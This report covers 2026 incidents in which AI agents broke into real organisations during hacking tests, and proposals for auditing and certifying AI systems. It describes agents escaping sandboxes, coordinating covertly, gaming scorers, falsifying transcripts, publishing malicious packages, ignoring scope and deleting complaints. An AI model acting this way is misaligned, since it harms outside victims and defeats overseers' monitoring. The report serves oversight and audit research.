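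OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, AP report in Broadband Breakfast, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

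The assurances about how OpenAI ran its tests are probably the easiest for a court to judge. Lawyers can compare a promise of constant oversight with the records of who was watching. A promise that a model is safe is much harder to disprove, because the company can argue about what "safe" means and what it could have known. This gives companies a reason to keep their declarations vague.

The fines alone would hardly deter a large developer. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, and the other remedies could cost far more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and according to Engadget's *California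 sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would also force it to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments.

The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of cases it identified, not of confirmed attacks on outsiders. A company with worse records would have had fewer cases to report. If developers learn from the suit that any failure they find may end up in a complaint, some will look less hard, unless the law also penalises them for not looking.

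## What companies, victims and government testers found in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, is unusually well documented. OpenAI and outside researchers have both published long reports. Readers can use them to compare when the company could have noticed what its agents were doing with when it actually noticed.

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about OpenAI's own network, which agents had also broken into. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on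 20 July realised that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents in training got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team saw one of them using an improvised message board to communicate with others. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a service the agents used crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

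Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these could have prompted an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents reportedly didn't yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

An auditor who checked controls as the White House accord describes might have found little wrong with the events of 27 June. The monitor worked, the alarm reached the staff on duty, and they investigated and made a decision. The decision was a mistake, but the auditor would have had to understand what the agents were doing to recognise that.

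OpenAI's investigators could also study the models' training records, and they found that training may have taught the models some of this behaviour. In one training run, according to Axios, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but instead broke in and copied the original, and the scoring system rewarded it for completing the task. This learned failure is much like the support agent's. A tester who had only the finished model might have discovered this behaviour but not its cause.

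OpenAI stresses that customers never used the models in this state. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and the tests ran without the safeguards of its products. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same hacking test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI was assessing its own models after the attack, when it already knew which failure to look for.

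Outside researchers explained the attack somewhat differently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In OpenAI's account, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their test online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because hiding the solutions better would remove only the first reason for the attack.

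The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all were small. Investigators depend on transcripts to find out what a model did, so a transcript that shows no misbehaviour may become weaker evidence as models get better at hacking.

OpenAI decided what the researchers would investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the starting date as 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' misbehaviour in May, their break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how it handled the first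 warnings.

The researchers took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take months.

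### Intrusions in old logs

OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own hacking tests, and by the next day it had found the three intrusions described earlier, the first of which dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In one of these cases, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour. This was a good result for ordinary security, but nobody connected the package with an AI test until Anthropic read its logs.

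Anthropic had the evidence in its files for up to three months, but nobody looked for it until a competitor had an accident.

The logs also show how the models' responses differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated. A newer research model stopped by itself once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

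All three intrusions started in test environments run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities. In May, a Gemini model had broken into three companies during one of Irregular's tests for Google. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case the model guessed a password to a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the intrusions only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

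*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement, because Gemini had stopped itself each time and the company's safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini had entered three companies' systems before it stopped, and a customer deciding whether to trust Google's own assessments would presumably have wanted to know that.

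These discoveries were probably connected. Anthropic checked its logs because of OpenAI's disclosure. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the developers around the same time, so Google may have learned about Gemini as a result of Anthropic's check. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the intrusions from April and May might still be undiscovered.

### An accident at the UK AI Security Institute

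Government testers also had an accident in the same month. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. Its staff had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access on so that the models could download tools. In ten of the runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

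In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

The misbehaviour started on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the network. They shut everything down within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents during a test, and it concedes it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

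The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models did not misbehave in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have a 12% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine runs (0.79⁹ ≈ 0.12), so each clean record is only weak evidence that the model misbehaves less often.

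AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery, even though they embarrassed the institute and two companies whose cooperation it needs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI disclosed another case, which Irregular had uncovered.

### How each case came to light

Two further cases became public in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's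 limits in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

| Case | When it happened | When it came to light | Who found or disclosed it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, by reviewing old test logs |
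| Gemini at three companies | May | Late July; public on 18 September | Irregular told Google; The Wall Street Journal told the public |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI followed up an alarm on its own network |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security staff, from unusual network traffic |
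| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | By September | Public in September | Australia's prime minister confirmed it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No known intrusion | September | OpenAI, in internal tests before release |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only known case of a developer's own tests catching the problem before a model reached someone else's systems. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the result, which is good evidence that a company can act on a self-assessment even against its commercial interests. But OpenAI was already under a lot of pressure, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general over Hugging Face.

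At both OpenAI and AISI, ordinary security monitoring, rather than a test of behaviour, raised the alarm that led to the investigation. Security controls can therefore reveal a learned failure if it takes the form of hacking. They would help the shop much less, because no unusual traffic leaves the network when the support agent deletes a complaint.

The table can't show how often self-testing works, because some failures are more likely than others to become public. Suppose that developers' models have 100 serious failures in a year. Tests catch 60 in time, and the developers announce three of those. The other 40 get through. Victims and log reviews expose ten of them, of which eight become public, and nobody notices the remaining 30. A reader would know about 11 failures and might conclude that tests catch 27% of them (three out of 11), although the real figure is 60%.

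If developers advertised the failures they caught and hid the rest, the bias would go the other way. Google's silence until September shows that a developer can hide failures, at least for a while. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, so even its review of 141,006 runs did not produce a final count.

The sample is also biased towards hacking. Most of these intrusions happened in tests where the models' task was to break into something, and Anthropic's July review covered only tests of that kind. Nobody has published a similar search of support agents' logs for deleted complaints. Victims are more likely to notice a break-in than a deleted complaint.

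### Different results for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra allows a more direct comparison between a developer's tests and a government's, because OpenAI and AISI both tested whether the model stayed within its limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

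AISI found the opposite in a narrower test. It gave the models a security exercise in a simulated world and recorded how often they carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) on targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

Both results could be right. Suppose a tempting opportunity for this kind of attack comes up once in every 10,000 tasks. There would be about five in 54,218 tasks, and at AISI's rates Astra would take one or two of them and Sol probably none. That difference would be too small to notice among the 34 and 73 flags for everything else. A developer could therefore truthfully certify that a model behaves better on average, even if the model is much more dangerous in one particular situation.

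AISI tested Astra with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. In AISI's view, the main limitation of the test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Some of the attacks may also have come from a misunderstanding. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But this can't fully explain the attacks, because in some of these cases Astra had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. It also occasionally completed an attack after AISI had rewritten the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope.

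Here a government tester seems to have found something that a developer's overall result had hidden. AISI tested the model before its release but published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

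Outsiders have a harder time comparing American government tests with those of developers. The White House talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating models' hacking risks but does not plan to release the details, according to Semafor. If federal testers found a failure that a developer had missed, the public might never learn of it.

AISI also measures what models can do, whether or not they would do it unasked. In December, it published results for a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had built to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

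The network had no security team watching it, and some of its standard Windows protections were off. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

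In certification, this result serves a different purpose from the supply-chain figures. A buyer can use it to judge how much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how likely the model is to do any.

### The case for compulsory government tests

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued in November that the government should have to review powerful models before anyone can use them. According to MeriTalk, he thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

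Security clearances help testers assess some dangers. To judge whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. The National Cyber Security Centre also helped check the design of AISI's Zero Energy network. But none of the 2026 intrusions required secret knowledge to discover, and Anthropic, for example, only had to read its own logs.

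Gottheimer also wants the reviews to have legal force, which almost no existing test of AI models has. His bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This is a sensible protection against endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the agency lacked the staff to review it in time.

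The strongest objection to Gottheimer's proposal is that it would review models too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the company never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so a review before release would not have covered it. The NSA's reviews would also focus on whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which leaves out more ordinary failures.

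Gottheimer's bill would partly address this by requiring developers to hand over information about a model's training and safety tests as well as the model itself. OpenAI found the likely source of its agents' behaviour in that kind of record, and an NSA reviewer might do the same even if the model behaved perfectly during the review.

### Independence and expertise

Hatheway, writing in May about a proposal for intelligence agencies to review AI models, doubts that federal vetting would be independent. The administration was considering a working group in which industry executives would help design the reviews, and a bad result wouldn't necessarily have kept a model off the market. She points out that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs take jobs in the private sector. A government that needs experts will therefore have to get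 them, or at least computing power, from the companies it is supposed to check.

She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and funding independent of the companies. The institutes could repeat developers' tests and publish the results, and they would also study subjects such as privacy that don't interest intelligence agencies much.

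AISI's record is the best evidence against the claim that cooperating with companies ruins a tester's independence. The institute could switch off the developers' filters only because the developers trusted it to, and it still published unflattering results about their models. Hatheway herself praises METR, whose researchers depended on OpenAI for access, accepted its limits on what they could investigate, and let it redact their report. More money and computers would not have changed those terms, although a law might have. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions.

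Her objection about consequences is harder to answer. AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra didn't stop OpenAI from selling the model. Publication may still lead customers to ask awkward questions, but a shop choosing a support agent is unlikely to read AISI's reports.

The case for self-certification is largely that companies can investigate faster and have better access to their own data. Anthropic needed about a day to find three intrusions among 141,006 runs, and it stopped all its hacking tests as soon as it saw the first signs. OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs and connected the attack on Hugging Face with what had happened in training. A government tester would have needed permission, secure copies of the data and probably legal help to do the same. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network came out about three months after the model's release, when OpenAI already had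 a successor.

But OpenAI had the same speed and access in May and June, when it failed to understand the warnings, and Anthropic had the same in April. Access lets a developer find a failure quickly only if someone there wants to look. An outside tester can provide a reason to look, even if it finds nothing itself, because a developer that expects an inspection will probably check its own logs first.

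### Immature methods on both sides

Semafor reports that the government doesn't yet have much in the way of methods for evaluating AI models, so critics who fear it is hiding them are mistaken. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress. It says that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and that the real value of the federal tests may be to give officials an early look at what is coming. It sees little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as "safe", because people use AI in every industry and safety tests depend on lessons from past mistakes.

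This is a persuasive argument against a general certificate of safety, but not against narrow claims about the results of a particular test. The analogy with aviation also supports more government involvement than Semafor suggests. Flying became safer partly because public investigators studied crashes and published the causes, so every manufacturer could learn from one company's disaster. A secret framework makes such learning harder. AISI used information from earlier incidents to assess GPT-6 Astra, which shows that this learning can take months instead of decades.

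The sceptics' more worrying argument is that government testers and developers use much the same methods. Both give a model a task in an artificial environment, switch off its safeguards, and search the transcripts for misbehaviour, often using another AI model. They also make similar mistakes. Incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all connected with Irregular's tests, so hiring an outside tester exposed all four companies to the same firm's mistakes. AISI misconfigured its exercise in July and its network in December.

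A second test adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose a developer's test and a government's test each detect 30% of flawed models. If they miss models independently, 49% of the flawed models will pass both (0.7 × 0.7). If they use the same methods and miss the same models, 70% will pass both, so the government's test adds nothing. In that case, the money would be better spent on a different kind of examination, such as a review of how the developer rewarded the model in training.

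The incidents suggest that both sides could improve their tests by including tasks that the agent has no legitimate way to complete. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were accidentally impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions similarly led the agent to conclude that there was no permitted way to succeed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. For example, a tester could give the support agent complaints from a customer whose parcel is lost but who isn't entitled to a refund, and then check the database. Such a customer would probably write at least three times, so this test would have a fair chance of exposing the deletions.

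A tester would think of this only because other models had already misbehaved under similar pressure. To assess a model fully, testers would also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, which AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question".

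## What a certificate should say and when it should lapse

Until testers can do that, a certificate can accurately describe only a particular examination of a particular system, and even identifying the system takes some care.

### What the examiner examined

The support agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and the setup the developer gives it, which includes a system prompt (which might tell it to offer a refund only if the parcel is lost), a set of tools, permissions that limit what each tool can do, and filters that block some messages and replies. If *s* stands for this setup, the agent's output is *f*(*x*; *w*, *s*), and a test result applies only to one combination of *w* and *s*. The developer can identify the weights with a checksum, and should record the setup just as exactly.

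Honest companies can get this wrong too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe configuration drift, in which the examiner tests one setup and customers get another. The weights may be identical, but somebody has relaxed a filter, switched on a memory feature or changed which model answers which customers. An examiner can also test the company's best-behaved model and overlook the rest. For example, the developer might submit its large model but use a smaller, cheaper one to answer the shop's messages at night. The certificate would be accurate about the large model but wouldn't cover the one answering night-time customers.

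### Changes that undo a result

Further training can change a model in ways that have little to do with the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On eight selected questions about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect practically disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class. Either result would be hard to guess from reading the code, so a developer shouldn't skip a retest just because the round of training was small.

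Ordinary development can also make a model worse. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The new model was less honest about what it had done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission. A customer therefore could not have relied on a certificate for GPT-6 Astra when buying its successor.

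A model that can work for longer may also reach situations that its tests never covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in. According to OpenAI, the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Staff who used it found failures that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from those failures. New tools and wider permissions create a similar problem. If the shop lets its agent send emails, the old tests won't cover what the agent might write to the courier.

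Removing safeguards can matter even more, since OpenAI's models were far more likely to break into infrastructure without ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

Even a repair creates a new version of a system. In April 2026, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique users could apply widely to get around its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI's finding therefore applied to a version OpenAI did not release, and the public had to take OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

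### Retests by date and by change

AIUC-1 requires retesting at least every three months. If the developer changes the support agent every two weeks, the tested version is in use for only 14 of those 90 days. If each change has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous failure, the chance that at least one of six changes introduces one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

Suppose the developer instead tests the agent after every change and withdraws any version that fails. With a detection rate of 60%, this reduces the risk to about 5%. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, six tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one. Engineers who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

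Retests triggered by change also depend on somebody noticing the change and reporting it. A developer that rents its model from another company may not know when the model is replaced. The change may also be in the customers rather than the agent. If a courier strike triples the number of third complaints, an agent that used to fail in 0.12% of conversations will fail in 0.36%.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them no longer held. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is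 no consensus on how big a change should trigger recertification. For the support agent, a reasonable rule might require a full retest after any change to its weights, tools or permissions, but only a short automatic one after a corrected typo in its system prompt.

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a certificate could state when its conclusions expire and what they leave out. Its forecast of the risks from OpenAI's further development covers only the next six months and assumes that progress doesn't suddenly break from the existing trend. METR also states that it did not assess the model's alignment.

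### Planting faults to test the examiner

Retests are worth little if the examiner is bad at finding faults. One way to measure the examiner's skill is to plant known faults, called seeded failures, in models. A government institute, or the standards authority that the AI companies are planning, could train 20 copies of a support agent to misbehave in different ways, mix them with 20 sound copies, and send them all to the examiner as if they were ordinary products. It would then publish the share of faults the examiner found.

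This is an old idea. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting errors in ordinary programs. Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of luggage to check whether staff notice them.

The organisers have to keep the faults secret and use new ones in each round, or examiners will learn to look for the old ones. Ideally, the examiner also shouldn't know which products are part of the experiment, since it might work harder on those. This is hard to hide if the examiner normally reads training records, because the organisers would have to produce convincing records for the faulty copies too.

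If the examiner finds 12 of the 20 faults, its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. At a true rate of 36%, the examiner would have a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or more faults, and at 81% it would have a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or fewer. Finding 120 of 200 faults would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%.

Even the rough figure is useful. If 20% of models are flawed before the examination and the false-alarm rate is 5%, about 9.5% of the models that pass are flawed. This share would be about 14% at one end of the interval and 5% at the other. The organisers should also publish how many sound copies the examiner wrongly flagged, because otherwise an examiner could get a perfect score by failing every model.

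Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The narrow extra training used to plant them may leave traces, and the organisers may think of the same kinds of failure that the examiner looks for. The developer has also usually fixed the obvious natural faults before an outside examiner arrives, so the remaining ones are probably harder to find than average.

On the other hand, people who plant faults can hide them, as the team that trained the sandbagging models did, whereas nobody tried to hide the support agent's habit of deleting complaints.

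A partial solution is to collect natural faults. When someone discovers a failure, the developer could keep the faulty version and later give it to examiners who haven't heard about the case. OpenAI's long-running model would be a good candidate, since one set of tests had already missed its failures. The collection would still contain only failures that someone eventually discovered, so the published detection rate should come with a description of the faults used.

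### Four levels of assurance

An examiner's detection rate depends on how much the examiner can see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions, the models' written reasoning, filters on or off, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 |
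| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
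| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 if investment started soon. At AAL-3, the audited company could no longer pay the auditors itself.

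The higher levels mainly protect customers from careless or dishonest companies. An auditor at AAL-4 could be almost certain that the developer had hidden nothing and still miss a failure the developer didn't know about. More access would probably help with the support agent, because an auditor at AAL-2 might notice in the training logs what it was rewarded for. But only a test with planted faults could show how often auditors recognise such clues. A certificate should therefore state both the level and the auditor's detection rate on that test.

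### Safety cases

At AAL-2, auditors also check most or all of the developer's safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

For the support agent, the main claim might be that it deletes only duplicate complaints. The developer could argue that training never rewarded deleting a genuine complaint, that tests included customers who wrote several times, and that staff would notice a wrongful deletion. This format helps because a critic can challenge each argument separately. Here the first argument is false, as anyone who looked at how the developer scored the agent could point out.

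On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

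According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, each case should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

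This is a sensible design for a document that can lapse. A rule that unexplained warnings invalidate the safety case might have forced a pause before the attack on Hugging Face, although the staff on call on 27 June thought they had an explanation.

These guidelines cover only training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, and it now also requires a safety review before employees can use a research model and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). thezvi's article on GPT-6.1 Astra calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but worries that safety arguments that enumerate risks can leave out a danger nobody thought of. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is a good suggestion, because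 even a blocked attempt is evidence about the model.

A safety case is still self-assessment, because the dissenter and all the senior reviewers work for OpenAI. Outside auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument.

### OpenAI's four outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine parts of its safety work from inside the company. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

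Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Six of its researchers will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. They will assess the claims that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Together, these claims are close to a safety case. Infobae reports that Apollo can examine training data, internal logs and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI.

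OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence weakens its conclusions. If an employee reveals something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal.

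METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

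Unlike planted faults, METR's search could provide an estimate of how well OpenAI detects natural failures. If METR found ten serious failures and OpenAI had already caught six of them, OpenAI's estimated detection rate would be roughly 60%. The estimate would be too high if both used similar methods, because they would tend to find the same failures.

Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It could find that the tests omit a whole type of situation, which is how the support agent's failure went unnoticed. But it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would examine how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers correct them. It plans to publish some findings,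 but thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall well short of this. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

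The agreements don't fit neatly into one assurance level. Apollo will see training records and interview staff, as auditors do at AAL-2, but AAL-2 auditors would also examine the company's practices more broadly. Any certificate based on these assessments would have to state which questions OpenAI had agreed to.

### A new certificate for the support agent

Suppose an outside examiner replays 3,000 of the shop's real conversations, with another AI model playing the customer, checks the database after each one, and finds that the agent wrongly deleted four complaints. The developer stops rewarding the agent for reducing open complaints, retrains it, and requires approval from the shop's staff before every deletion. The examiner then tests the new version on 3,000 fresh conversations and finds no failures. The shop could receive the following instead of the word "secure".

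| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version | Support agent 2.4, with the attached checksum and system prompt |
| Conditions | Messages in English; the agent can look up orders, change addresses and refund up to $50; staff approve all deletions |
| Claim | When an honest customer makes an ordinary request, the agent changes only the records that the request concerns |
| Tests | An outside examiner, paid by the developer, ran 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the shop's last three months, read the training records, and found no failures |
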